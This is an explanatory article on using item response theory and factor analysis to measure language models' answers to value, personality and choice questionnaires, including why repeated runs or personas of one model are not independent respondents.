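# Item response theory models of language models' answers to value and choice questions

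## What does an item response model assume about an answer?

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models for the answers that a group of respondents give to a set of questions. Each model explains an answer by the respondent's place on a hidden scale and a few fixed properties of the question. Psychologists and educational testers developed the theory for human respondents. Georg Rasch published the simplest version in 1960, Allan Birnbaum published the two-parameter version in 1968, and Fumiko Samejima extended the theory to graded answers in 1969. International school surveys such as PISA now rely on IRT, as do health questionnaires, personality tests and studies of how legislators vote (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021, *Item Response Theory*).

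More recently, researchers have used language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) in place of human respondents. Much of this work concerns tests with an answer key. For instance, Fang, Oberski and Nguyen (2024), in *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed benCHmarking of Large Language Models*, compared two language models with 56 human populations on eighth-grade mathematics. Researchers can also apply the same formulas to questions without a key, such as whether it is wrong to lie to spare someone's feelings, but the terms in the formulas then take on a different meaning.

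### Why not take the average?

Suppose four respondents answer yes or no to four statements about honesty. The answers here are invented, and a yes always counts towards honesty.

| Respondent | Lying for personal gain is wrong | A friend deserves an unwelcome truth | A white lie to spare feelings is wrong | Newspapers should print corrections on page one | Share of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
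| A | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.75 |
| B | yes | yes | no | yes | 0.75 |
| C | yes | yes | no | no | 0.50 |
| D | yes | no | no | yes | 0.50 |

In the last column, A has the same score as B, and C has the same score as D. Both ties look doubtful. A rejects even white lies and B does not, and B matches A's score only because of a statement about newspaper layout, which has little to do with personal honesty. Everyone says yes to the first statement, so it adds a quarter to each score and doesn't help tell them apart. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, similarly criticize average accuracy on tests of language models because it gives equal weight to a question that nearly all models get right and one that sharply divides them.

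Missing answers make this problem worse. A fifth respondent who saw only the first two statements, which are the mildest, and agreed with both would average 1.00 and rank as the most honest of the five. As Chen and colleagues point out, total scores suit cases where everyone answers the same items, but they lose power or become unusable when respondents get different ones.

### Position, difficulty and discrimination

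In place of the average, IRT estimates each respondent's latent position, written θ (theta). In the example the hidden scale would run from indifference about lying to great strictness about it. Every item has a place on the same scale, its difficulty b, which is the latent position at which a respondent has an even chance of saying yes. In the one-parameter logistic model (1PL), which many authors call the Rasch model, only the distance between the two matters:

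P(yes) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A respondent at the item's difficulty says yes with probability 0.50. The probability is 0.73 one unit above the difficulty, 0.88 two units above, and 0.27 one unit below.

The 1PL draws the same curve for every item and merely slides it to the left or right. That is too strict if the newspaper statement hardly depends on the trait. The two-parameter model (2PL) therefore gives each item its own discrimination a, which sets how steeply the chance of a yes changes with θ:

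P(yes) = σ(a(θ − b))

If an item has a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, the probability of a yes at θ = 1 is σ(1.5 × (1 − 0.5)) = σ(0.75) = 0.68. At θ = 0 it is σ(−0.75) = 0.32. For an item with the same difficulty but a = 0.3, the probabilities would be 0.54 and 0.46, so a yes would be weak evidence about a respondent's θ.

Discrimination also determines how much each answer counts. When everyone answers the same items, the 2PL ranks respondents by the sum of the discriminations of the items they endorsed. If the first three statements in the table each have a discrimination of 1.5 and the newspaper statement has 0.3, the totals are 4.5 for A, 3.3 for B, 3.0 for C and 1.8 for D. This breaks both ties and puts B much closer to C than to A. The 1PL weights all items equally, so the ties remain.

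If test takers answer the same items and the items discriminate equally, the 1PL and the 2PL give the same proficiency estimate to everyone with the same number of correct answers, because b does not appear in the weighted total. This limits a common argument for IRT. Fang and colleagues imagine one easy item and two hard ones, and hold that a test taker who solves the two hard items shows more proficiency than one who solves the easy item and one hard item, though both have the same accuracy. The argument does hold if the two answered different pairs of items, because difficulty then affects their estimates, as with the fifth respondent above.

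The second parameter is not always worth adding. Bürkner (2019), in *Bayesian Item Response Modeling in R with brms and Stan*, fitted both models to the answers of 316 people to 24 items on verbal aggression. The 2PL's discrimination estimates were mostly between 1.2 and 1.5, so similar that the latent positions from the two models correlated at r = 1. The 2PL scored 5.97 better on a cross-validation measure of predictive fit, with a standard error of 4.78. For those data, a plain count of endorsed items would have ranked people about as well. Whether the same is true of value statements put to language models depends on how much the statements differ in discrimination, which researchers have to estimate.

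Published parameter values depend on how the model is written. Some authors write the 2PL as σ(aθ + d), where d = −ab. Others multiply the expression inside σ by about 1.7, which brings the logistic curve close to the normal curve of older models. Takayama and Shimizu use 1.702, so the discrimination of 1.5 above would be 0.88 in their units.

### Ordered answers

Many questionnaires offer a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Samejima's graded response model (GRM) breaks such an item into a series of yes/no steps. Does the answer reach at least "disagree"? At least "agree"? "Strongly agree"? If the four categories have the numbers 0 to 3, then for k = 1, 2 and 3

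P(Y ≥ k) = σ(a(θ − b_k))

Each step has a threshold b_k, the latent position at which a respondent has a 50% chance of answering at that step or above. The thresholds increase with each step. All the steps of an item share one discrimination, or slope, because curves with different slopes would cross, and beyond the crossing a category would have a negative probability.

The chance of an answer in one particular category is the chance of reaching at least that category minus the chance of reaching at least the next one up. For an item with a = 2 and thresholds at −1, 0 and 1, a respondent at θ = 0.5 has a σ(3) = 0.95 chance of reaching at least "disagree", a σ(1) = 0.73 chance of reaching at least "agree", and a σ(−1) = 0.27 chance of reaching "strongly agree".

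| Category | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 1 − 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Disagree | 0.95 − 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Agree | 0.73 − 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Strongly agree | 0.27 | 0.27 |

With two categories, the GRM has only one threshold and is the same as the 2PL. With more than two, its advantage over averaging the codes 0 to 3 is that the steps between categories can differ in length. For example, the thresholds might be −2, −1 and 3 for a statement that people readily accept but seldom accept strongly. Researchers use the GRM for attitudes as well as for symptoms and exam marks. *Violence Against Women* (2026), for instance, applied it to a questionnaire for high school students in Apulia.

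### Local independence and the single dimension

The formulas so far concern one answer at a time. To deal with a whole row of the table, IRT adds the assumption of local independence: once θ is fixed, the answer to one item carries no information about the answer to another. The probability of the row is then a product,

P(y₁, y₂, …, y_J | θ) = P(y₁ | θ) × P(y₂ | θ) × … × P(y_J | θ)

where y₁ is the answer to the first item and J the number of items. If two items both have a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, a respondent at θ = 1 says yes to both with probability 0.68 × 0.68 = 0.46.

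Answers to different items can still be related across the whole group. Say half the respondents are at θ = 0 and half at θ = 1. Then half of all answers to each item are yes, and if the answers were unrelated, 25 per cent of respondents would say yes to both items. The actual figure is 28 per cent, because a respondent who says yes to the first item is more likely to belong to the higher half. Within each half, the answers are unrelated. Local independence requires that differences in θ account for every association between items.

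Local independence fails when two items share something besides the trait, such as a sentence frame, or when the respondent can see an earlier answer and keeps to it. The estimate of θ then seems more precise than it is. In the 2PL, an item contributes a²P(1 − P) of statistical information about θ, where P is the probability of a yes. The item above contributes 0.56 for a respondent at θ = 0.5, where it is most informative, but only 0.05 for one at θ = 3, who would almost certainly say yes. The contributions of separate items add up (*Optimized questionnaire item selection for tracking the progression of motor symptoms*, 2026, gives the corresponding rule for the GRM), but the sum is correct only under local independence. Without it, twenty rewordings of one statement would be counted as twenty separate pieces of evidence.

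The formulas also give each respondent only one θ. Two respondents with the same θ must have the same chance of each answer on every item, and if all discriminations are positive, a respondent with a higher θ must be more likely to say yes to every item. This assumption is about how respondents differ in their answers, and it doesn't require honesty to be a single thing inside any respondent. A one-dimensional model can still be fitted to data that break the assumption. If some items measure strictness about lying and others measure trust in newspapers, the fit still produces one number per respondent, a blend that depends on the mix of items. Multidimensional models replace aθ with a sum, a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ and so on, and then need further conventions for orienting the axes.

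### Fixing the scale and fitting the model

The answers don't determine where the zero of the scale lies, how long its unit is or which end is up. In the worked case, θ was 1, b was 0.5 and a was 1.5. If we double every position and difficulty, then add 10 to each, and halve every discrimination, θ becomes 12, b becomes 11 and a becomes 0.75, but the probability is still 0.68. The same is true for every respondent and item, so we couldn't tell the two versions apart with any amount of data. Changing the sign of every θ, b and a also leaves the probabilities unchanged.

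Researchers settle this by convention. Chen and colleagues describe the usual choice, which is to give the latent positions a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Bürkner fixes the direction by allowing only positive discriminations, which suits his data because a yes always endorses some aggressive act. If agreement with some items indicates less of the trait, the researcher has to reverse the coding of those items first or fix the direction in another way. Bürkner's two fits also show how the unit and the slope trade off. His 1PL model fixes the slope at 1, and the estimated spread of the latent positions is 1.39. When he fixes the spread at 1 instead, in his 2PL model, the estimated slopes are around 1.2 to 1.5.

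So θ = 0 marks the average of the group that supplied the data, not a neutral opinion. *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016) stresses that ability estimates are on the scale of the population used to estimate the item parameters. Refitting the model after replacing half the group may change a respondent's θ even if its answers stay the same. The scale therefore depends on what counts as a respondent. Takayama and Shimizu argue that repeated queries to one fixed language model may reduce noise but add no independent respondents.

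Fitting means looking for values of a, b and θ that make the observed table probable. Every extra respondent brings an extra unknown θ, however, and if one estimates all of these jointly with the item parameters while the number of items stays fixed, the item estimates do not settle on the true values even in an endless sample. Marginal maximum likelihood, the most common method today, gets round this. It treats the latent positions as draws from a distribution, usually a normal one, and averages the probability of each respondent's row over that distribution. It then multiplies the averages across respondents and searches for the item parameters that make the product largest, often with an algorithm that Bock and Aitkin introduced in 1981. Estimates of individual positions follow once the item parameters are in hand. (The multiplication across respondents presupposes that the rows are independent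 of one another, which is a separate assumption from local independence within a row.)

Bayesian estimation puts prior distributions on the item parameters too. It usually draws thousands of sets of values from the posterior, which is the distribution of the unknowns given the data and the priors. The spread of the draws shows how uncertain each estimate is. Bürkner prefers to let the items share a prior, which pulls extreme estimates towards the middle and makes them less sensitive to noise.

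### When no answer is correct

The term "difficulty" for b comes from testing and doesn't suit opinion questions, such as whether white lies are wrong. For these, *Measuring religious morality using very limited poll responses* (2018) interprets b as the statement's location on the opinion continuum. In the honesty example, b is the degree of strictness at which yes and no are equally likely.

The meaning of a high θ also changes. On a mathematics test, the answer key determines which end of the scale is good. On a value questionnaire, the researcher decides which answer to code as 1 and names the scale after reading the items. The opposite coding would reverse the scale and fit equally well. A high θ means more of whatever the items have in common. In Bürkner's data, for example, someone with a high θ reports wanting to curse, scold and shout. Whether more is better is a moral question,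 and how well the model fits doesn't show the answer.

Political scientists have long worked with data of this kind, since a vote in parliament has no correct answer either. They call θ the legislator's ideal point. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation*, start from a standard derivation that shows where the 2PL's shape could come from. Each vote offers two outcomes on the scale, ζ if the bill passes and ψ if it fails. A legislator dislikes each outcome by the square of its distance from θ, give or take some noise. When one subtracts the two, the θ² terms cancel and leave

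2(ζ − ψ)θ + ψ² − ζ²

which is a straight line in θ, as in the 2PL (with a normal curve in place of the logistic one). The item's location works out as the midpoint between the two outcomes: with ζ = 1.5 and ψ = −0.5 it is 0.5. Its discrimination is proportional to the distance between the outcomes divided by the size of the noise. A steep curve may therefore mean that the options lie far apart, or that respondents choose between them with little noise, and the yes/no answers alone do not separate the two.

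The straight line means that the chance of a yes can only rise or only fall as θ increases, so the model can't represent a proposal that both extremes reject. In November 2021 all six members of "the Squad", a group of progressive Democrats in the US House of Representatives, voted with conservative Republicans against an infrastructure bill, in protest at what they saw as too weak a commitment to the rest of their programme. Conventional methods treat such votes as signs of moderation. In the previous House, where the Squad had also cast protest votes, one of these methods ranked Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as more conservative than 69 per cent of Democrats. Seo and colleagues let individual votes depart from the curve, with a penalty that keeps most departures at zero, and their estimate puts her in the progressive wing. The same problem can arise with value statements. "Lying is wrong in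 most cases" may get a no both from a respondent who sees little harm in lying and from one who thinks it is wrong in every case.

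## Can repeated samples from one model count as separate respondents?

A language model usually samples its answer from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question yes on one request and no on the next. A researcher can therefore put the four honesty statements to one model 500 times and have 500 rows of data the same day, whereas a survey would need 500 people. A table with one row per model takes more effort. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) had to query 50 different models to fill 50 rows.

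IRT software accepts both tables and reports difficulties, discriminations and latent positions for each, but the discriminations for the first table may not measure anything.

### One model, one item per conversation

Suppose the researcher opens a new conversation for every item and never changes the wording or the settings. The model then has a fixed probability p_j of saying yes to item j, and each answer is an independent draw. Write Y_j = 1 for a yes to item j and 0 for a no. For two items j and k, the chance of a yes to both in the same run is p_j × p_k, so

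Cov(Y_j, Y_k) = P(both yes) − p_j p_k = p_j p_k − p_j p_k = 0

Suppose the model accepts the statement about white lies with probability 0.7 and the one about newspapers with probability 0.4. Then it accepts both in 28 per cent of runs. It accepts the newspaper statement in 40 per cent of the runs where it accepts the one about white lies, and in the same share of the runs where it rejects it.

The answers recorded as run 17 come from separate requests, linked only by the run number the researcher gave them. Shuffling each column of the table separately would therefore leave the table just as probable. Doing the same with human respondents' answers would ruin the data, because it would put one person's views on lying in the same row as another person's views on newspapers.

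The runs will still have different totals. If a model says yes to each of 20 items with probability 0.7, the average total is 14, but three or four runs in a hundred will total 18 or more and about five will total 10 or fewer. The high-scoring runs are no stricter than the low-scoring ones, because both have the same chance of a yes on a twenty-first item.

In the 2PL, two items with positive discriminations must covary if the runs differ in θ. If every pair has zero covariance, then at most one item can have a nonzero discrimination, and the data can't determine its value because there is no second item for it to covary with. In the form σ(aθ + d), the correct description of the table is a = 0 for every item, with d equal to the log-odds of a yes (0.85 for a probability of 0.7). In the form σ(a(θ − b)), the difficulty b = −d/a diverges as a approaches zero. The 1PL has a fixed slope, so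 the estimated spread of the latent positions shrinks to zero instead.

Adding more runs of the same model doesn't help. With 100 runs, the correlations between unrelated items vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so roughly nine of the 190 pairs among 20 items will have a correlation beyond ±0.2 by chance. A model fitted to so few runs may well produce some discriminations that look acceptable, especially if the software allows only positive values, as in Bürkner's analysis. With 10,000 runs, the standard deviation falls to 0.01 and the discriminations shrink.

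All of this requires that the settings really stay fixed. The temperature is a setting that controls how often a model departs from its likeliest answer. With two options, the probability of a yes at temperature T is σ(z/T), where z is the log-odds of a yes at T = 1. If a researcher uses 0.5 for some runs and 1 for others, an item with z = 1 drops from 0.88 to 0.73 at the higher temperature, and one with z = −1 rises from 0.12 to 0.27. The items now covary, and a 2PL would recover a dimension, but the dimension would be temperature. An update to the model halfway through data collection could have a similar effect. (Changing the prompt or adding a persona also makes runs differ, and raises questions of its own.)

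### Pooling runs from several models

Now put runs from several models into one table. Within each model the covariance is still zero, but a yes on one item is now a clue as to which model produced the row, and hence to the other answers in it. The covariance over the whole table is the average covariance within models plus the covariance between their probabilities. The first part is zero, so

Cov(Y_j, Y_k) = Cov(p_mj, p_mk)

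where p_mj is the probability that model m says yes to item j, and the covariance on the right runs over models.

Suppose two models have equal numbers of runs. The first says yes to two items with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and the second with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. The first model says yes to both items in 72 per cent of its runs and the second in 6 per cent, so the overall rate is 39 per cent. Across all runs, the items get a yes 60 and 50 per cent of the time, so their covariance is 0.39 − (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.09. The four probabilities alone give the same figure, because each lies 0.3 from its item's average and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

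The number of models therefore limits how well discrimination can be estimated. Extra runs locate each model's point more precisely but add no points. Two points always lie on a straight line, so with two models, any pair of items on which they differ will look perfectly related. With six models, the probabilities for two unrelated items will correlate beyond ±0.81 about one time in twenty, if they are roughly normally distributed. That threshold falls to ±0.40 with 25 models and ±0.28 with 50.

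### What 630 rows are worth

Survey statisticians met this problem long ago with pupils from the same class or patients from the same clinic. Their correction, the design effect, turns a number of clustered rows n into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (R − 1)ρ)

Here R is the number of rows per cluster (runs per model), and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between clusters.

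Six models, the number used in a study of political statements discussed later, produce 630 rows if each is run 105 times. If half the variance lies between models (ρ = 0.5), the denominator is 1 + 104 × 0.5 = 53, and the 630 rows are equivalent to 11.9 independent rows. If ρ is 0.9, the denominator is 94.6, and they are equivalent to 6.7.

| Table | Rows | Worth at ρ = 0.5 | Worth at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
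| 6 models, 10 runs each | 60 | 10.9 | 6.6 |
| 6 models, 105 runs each | 630 | 11.9 | 6.7 |
| 6 models, 210 runs each | 1,260 | 11.9 | 6.7 |
| 7 models, 105 runs each | 735 | 13.9 | 7.8 |
| 25 models, 30 runs each | 750 | 48.4 | 27.7 |

Doubling the runs from 105 to 210 adds almost nothing to the effective number of rows, while a seventh model adds one or two. However many runs there are, the effective number cannot exceed the number of models divided by ρ. Six models can count as twelve rows because each row comes from a single noisy pass. At ρ = 0.5 such a row is half chance, so it takes twelve of them to match six models whose probabilities are known exactly.

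Ordinary IRT software treats rows as independent, so its standard errors for the 630 rows would be about seven times too small at ρ = 0.5 and nearly ten times too small at ρ = 0.9. The formula is exact for an average and only a rough guide for a discrimination parameter, but in both cases having only six models limits how much information the data can provide.

The two values of ρ are assumptions, but Plisiecki and colleagues have data close to both. Three of their items appeared twice with identical prompts. In the 139 cases where a model gave a valid answer both times, the two answers matched 70.5 per cent of the time and correlated at 0.55. Because both answers came from the same model, this correlation estimates ρ for a single answer. Random variation partly averages out over many items, and for 35 items that each appeared in two questionnaires, the averages correlated at 0.915. So ρ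 may be about 0.5 for one answer and 0.9 for a long scale, although the single-answer estimate rests on only three items.

### All items in one conversation

Many researchers put the whole questionnaire into one conversation, or even into one prompt. The model then answers item 5 with its answers to items 1 to 4 in view, and the probability of a row becomes

P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂) × …

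If a model's answer to one item affects its answer to the next, the answers can covary across runs of that single model. Suppose the model says yes to the first item half the time, and to the second with probability 0.8 after a yes and 0.2 after a no. Each item gets a yes in half of all runs, but both get a yes in 40 per cent of runs, compared with 25 per cent if the answers were independent. The covariance is 0.15. If answers throughout a questionnaire depend on each other in this way, a 2PL model will estimate high discriminations and spread the runs out along the scale.

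It is less clear what the covariance means. It may be carry-over, where the model repeats the last number it gave or avoids contradicting itself. Or the model may have adopted a stance early in the run, such as that of a strict moralist, which then influences its later answers. Either way, the run differs from a human respondent, who arrives with a position. Under a fixed prompt and fixed settings, all runs have the same answer probabilities at the first item, so any difference in those probabilities between two runs at item 5 must come from the text each has produced by then. If a run has a latent position at all, it develops during the run and is partly caused by the first answer, whereas in the 2PL the position exists beforehand and causes all the answers.

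Changing the item order would help distinguish carry-over from a stance. Carry-over from the last answer should link neighbouring items most strongly, and those links should change with the order. A stance should link items that are far apart as well. Carry-over also breaks local independence.

### Tests with runs as respondents

Most of the published tests use factor analysis, a linear method related to IRT. An item's loading on a factor corresponds to its discrimination in IRT. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher states in advance which items belong to which factor, then checks how well that pattern reproduces the observed associations between items. Two common measures of fit are the comparative fit index (CFI), which should be at least 0.95, and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which should be at most 0.06.

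Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 60-item questionnaire that measures five personality traits in people, aiming for 100 completed questionnaires per setting. When nothing distinguished one run from another, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same answer every time to most items, at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, both in fresh contexts and in a single conversation. The analysis failed because an item whose answers never vary can't covary with other items.

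To obtain variation, the researchers either added personas to the prompt or supplied an answer to the first question and had the language model answer the rest in the same conversation. Neither method reproduced the pattern found in human answers. With personas, the five-factor model reached a CFI between 0.24 and 0.58, depending on the language model and on whether the items shared a conversation. Human answers to a similar questionnaire reached 0.71, which also falls short of the usual standard. With a supplied first answer, even single-trait models fit poorly, with average CFIs of 0.39 for Llama 2, 0.63 for GPT-4 and 0.74 for GPT-3.5.

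Yet in the planted setting Llama 2 had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.96. Alpha is a standard index of how strongly a scale's items vary together, and psychologists would normally welcome such a high value. Here it may only reflect the planted answer's influence on the later ones. Sühr and colleagues warn against interpreting alpha when the factor model doesn't fit.

A year later, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, collected 401 runs from each of three GPT models and compared them with answers from 365 people. They used the HEXACO-60, which has 60 items on six personality traits, and a 42-item scale of dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. They put all 102 statements in one prompt and varied the temperature between 0 and 1 from run to run.

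GPT-4 Turbo was excluded because several items had no variation; in all 401 runs it disagreed as strongly as possible with every statement about sadistic cruelty. For the other two models, the dark-trait items shared too little variance to justify a factor analysis. On the HEXACO-60, the six-factor model had a CFI of 0.75 and an RMSEA of 0.07 in the human sample, which the researchers call mediocre. For GPT-3.5 Turbo it gave correlations between factors above 1, which is impossible, and for GPT-4 the estimation did not converge. An exploratory analysis, which lets the data suggest the factors, did find some, but in both models the first consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items. Differences between runs in their general tendency to agree would produce this pattern. Further batches of 401 runs at ten fixed temperatures gave no sensible structure either, so the varying temperature was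 not the only cause.

Peereboom and colleagues conclude that human questionnaires don't measure the same traits in language models and that the traits may not exist in them. This conclusion is stronger than their table supports, because it assumes that a model resembles a population and that each run draws a new member. If a model instead resembles an individual, as they concede it might, there is no reason to expect its runs to show the human structure, just as one person filling in the HEXACO-60 on 401 days would not reproduce the differences between people.

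They reply that even in an individual, dark traits should go with low honesty and humility. In GPT-3.5 Turbo the correlations were positive, at 0.40 to 0.41, compared with −0.33 to −0.57 in people. But correlations across one respondent's runs measure how its answers fluctuate together, and they can have either sign. For example, a person who ticks higher numbers on some days than on others would show positive correlations between any two scales on which agreement counts towards the trait.

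*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on the validity of psychological research with language models, cites the study as evidence that factor models from human research fit language models' answers poorly. This evidence comes from runs of single models, so it can't show whether the same traits separate one model from another.

The third study did use IRT, on questions with an answer key. In *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation*, Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2024) put 20 college algebra problems in one prompt and ran it 150 times on each of six models. They used item difficulties from a Rasch model fitted to human answers to place the runs on the human ability scale. The standard deviation of ability was 0.98 across people but only 0.29 to 0.58 across runs of any one model.

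Even that narrow spread may be mostly noise. A Rasch item contributes at most 0.25 of information, so 20 items contribute at most 5, and the standard error of an ability estimate is at least 1/√5, or about 0.45. If the published figures describe the estimates for individual runs, they are about what we would expect if a single student of constant ability took the test 150 times. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 each question separately, they got "degenerate outcomes", which they don't describe further, but independent answers would leave no stable differences in ability between runs.

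The differences between models were much larger. Mean ability ranged from −1.81 for Llama 2 to 0.37 for Llama 3, and a mixture of models came closer to the human spread than any single model did. The six means and standard deviations give a ρ of nearly 0.8, but this estimate depends heavily on Llama 2, and without that model ρ drops to just under 0.5.

The runs were more useful for estimating item difficulty. When Liu and colleagues re-estimated the difficulties from GPT-3.5's runs alone, the results correlated at 0.83 with those estimated from human answers. The correlation was 0.72 for GPT-4, 0.18 for Llama 3 and −0.01 for Llama 2. This is consistent with the zero-covariance result, because ranking items by difficulty requires only the share of correct answers to each, which 150 runs supply even if they don't differ in ability.

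In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines*, Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues (2025) asked five newer models to simulate students answering a 44-item questionnaire on motivation and learning strategies. They judged Gemini 2 Flash the most promising and found that its answers varied considerably and formed dimensions in line with theory, but they also reported discrepancies and advised caution. Even if a model reproduced the differences between students well, the simulated students would not be independent respondents for a scale of language models.

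### Using runs to locate each model

The proper use of repeated runs is to estimate the probability of each answer. If the true probability is 0.7, the estimate from R runs has a standard error of √(0.21/R), or 0.08 for 30 runs and 0.05 for 100. The size of this error limits which differences between models one can detect. A model at 0.7 and another at 0.6 are less than one standard error of the difference apart with 30 runs each, but about three standard errors apart with 400 runs each. If a model says yes in all 100 of 100 runs, its probability of saying no is probably below 3 per cent.

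Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked 25 models to rate 240 statements about a chatbot's habits, such as giving more background than the user asked for, on a five-point scale. Each model rated each statement 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation. For the seven models whose answer probabilities were available, the average of these ratings agreed almost perfectly with the exact expected answer (a mean correlation of 0.999). Unlike the GPT models of 2023, none of the 25 gave a constant answer to any item.

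He split the runs into two halves, each with 25 × 15 = 375 rows, and weighted every row by 1/15, so the analysis counted 25 respondents instead of 375. This is the strictest choice for the design effect, ρ = 1. He found five factors, including guardedness and verbosity. The same factors appeared when he removed all variation within models by analysing only the 25 rows of averages. The congruence, a measure of similarity between loadings where 1 means a perfect match, was at least 0.990. This is expected from the derivation above, because independent answers within a model add to the variance of each item but not to the covariances.

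The two halves of runs also agreed closely, with congruences of at least 0.957. Both halves come from the same 25 models, so this shows that 15 runs suffice to locate each model, but not that another 25 models would yield the same factors. Leaving out one developer at a time is a better check. Four of the factors changed little, but the congruence for verbosity fell to 0.611 without OpenAI's four models. As Contreras points out, models from one developer share training data and methods, so even 25 overstates the number of independent respondents.

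Averaging repeated answers also reduces the noise that weakens correlations between items. Plisiecki and colleagues took one answer per item from each model and argue that the resulting noise makes their findings conservative. If 0.55 is a fair estimate of ρ for their items, two items whose expected answers correlate at 0.8 across models would correlate at only 0.44 with one answer per item, and at 0.74 with the average of ten. Even with this noise, a single component accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance in their 45 questionnaire scores.

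One can also keep the counts and fit the 2PL to them directly, with one θ per model and, say, 74 yeses out of 105 for an item. This removes the spurious respondents, but a model may still agree unusually often with one statement for reasons unrelated to the trait. That tendency affects all 105 answers to the statement, so local independence still fails unless the formula has a separate term for the tendency.

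## Can prompt variants and personas count as respondents?

When a model answers each item in a new conversation under a fixed prompt, its answers to different items don't covary across runs, so an IRT model has no covariance to explain. Many researchers therefore use a different prompt for each row of the response matrix. The answers then covary, but the meaning of the latent position depends on what varies between the prompts.

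Some changes to a prompt should not change the model's answer. For example, a researcher may ask "Do you agree that a white lie to spare feelings is wrong?" in one row and "Would you say that a white lie to spare feelings is wrong?" in the next, or list "no" before "yes". Telling the model to adopt a persona, such as a strict judge or a salesman who bends the truth, should change its answer.

A table might have 200 rows from one model, each with its own paraphrase or option order. If listing "yes" first raises the log-odds of a yes by 0.8 on every item, the rows with "yes" first will have higher totals, and the 2PL will place them higher on the scale. Here θ measures how strongly a wording pushes this model towards yes. Items that are more sensitive to the wording get higher discriminations, which would normally be read as a sign of a good item, but this sensitivity is a defect in an item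 meant to measure values.

When personas are the respondents, θ is the position of the assigned character as the model portrays it. The spread of θ shows how far the model complies with the persona instructions, since a model that ignored them would have no spread. An item discriminates well if the model's answer to it follows the character closely. Researchers have used this design for personality and values, and a study of 50 personas, discussed later, used it for forced choices.

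### Nineteen values on a circle

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged 19 basic human values in a circle. People who give high priority to one value tend to give high priority to its neighbours and low priority to the values opposite it. Self-direction, for example, lies next to stimulation, and both conflict with conformity. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' answers have the same pattern.

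Researchers gave six models a 57-item questionnaire in which each item describes a person. The model rates on a six-point scale how similar that person is to itself or to its persona. Each model completed the questionnaire 300 times under each of five prompts, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. For every combination of model, prompt and temperature, the researchers correlated the 19 values across the 300 completed questionnaires and drew a map that places strongly correlated values close together. They then rotated this map to match one based on data from 53,472 people and added up the squared distances between each value's positions on the two maps.

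| Addition to the basic instructions | Squared distance from the human map (range over models and temperatures) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.42–0.92 |
| A title and surname | 0.12–0.71 |
| Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| A character sketch that the model wrote itself | 0.22–0.58 |
| One value that the character holds ("Value Anchor") | 0.10–0.23 |

Without an addition to the prompt, the answers hardly varied from run to run, and for Gemma 2 27B at temperature 0 some values didn't vary at all. The Value Anchor prompt has the model answer as a person who is, for instance, "obeying all rules and laws". This prompt produced the most human-like maps overall, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 with the human structure.

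The anchors did not always do best. For Gemma 2 27B at temperature 0.7, the demographic details did slightly better (0.15 against 0.17), and for GPT-4 at the same temperature, the character sketches tied with the anchors at 0.22. So a prompt can bring out the human pattern without naming a value. But the demographic details are not reliable, since Gemini 1.0 Pro got a poor 0.75 with them.

### What did the prompts supply?

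Rozen and colleagues also found that the anchored value gets the highest score and that the other values' scores fall with their distance from it around the circle. In all models except Gemma 2 9B, this decline roughly follows a sine wave.

This profile is enough to produce the circle. Suppose that a model with an anchor at angle α gives the value at angle φ a score of cos(φ − α), plus a constant. If the anchors are evenly spread round the circle, the correlation across rows between the values at φ₁ and φ₂ is

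Corr(φ₁, φ₂) = cos(φ₁ − φ₂)

With 19 values evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours are 19 degrees apart and correlate at 0.95. Values a quarter of the circle apart correlate at about 0, and values on opposite sides correlate at nearly −1.

If the researcher keeps only two anchors, from opposite sides of the circle, every row has one of two profiles, each the mirror image of the other. Any two values that vary then correlate at either 1 or −1, so the values fall on a line instead of a circle, even though the model responds to each anchor exactly as before. The number of dimensions in such a table therefore depends on which personas the researcher chose.

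The number of rows also overstates the sample size. If the 300 rows use the 19 anchors about equally often, each anchor accounts for about 16 rows, and at temperature 0 those rows should be almost identical, so the sample is effectively 19 characters.

Rozen and colleagues reply, reasonably, that each prompt mentions only one value, so the scores for the other 18 must come from the model. The researchers chose prompts spread around the circle of values, and the model gave lower scores to values farther from the prompted one. To do this, it must somehow represent that someone devoted to obeying rules probably cares little for novelty. But this is knowledge of how values go together in people, and it does not show that GPT-4 and Gemini, without a persona, differ from each other along the same circle.

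### When the same personas fail

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, give strong evidence that the prompts don't supply the whole structure. If they did, every model would show it under the same prompts. The study used 1,250 prompts, one for each combination of 50 short biographies, five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer scale. The biographies come from a dialogue dataset and mostly concern everyday matters ("I like to garden", "I drive a truck"), although a few mention a trait such as shyness.

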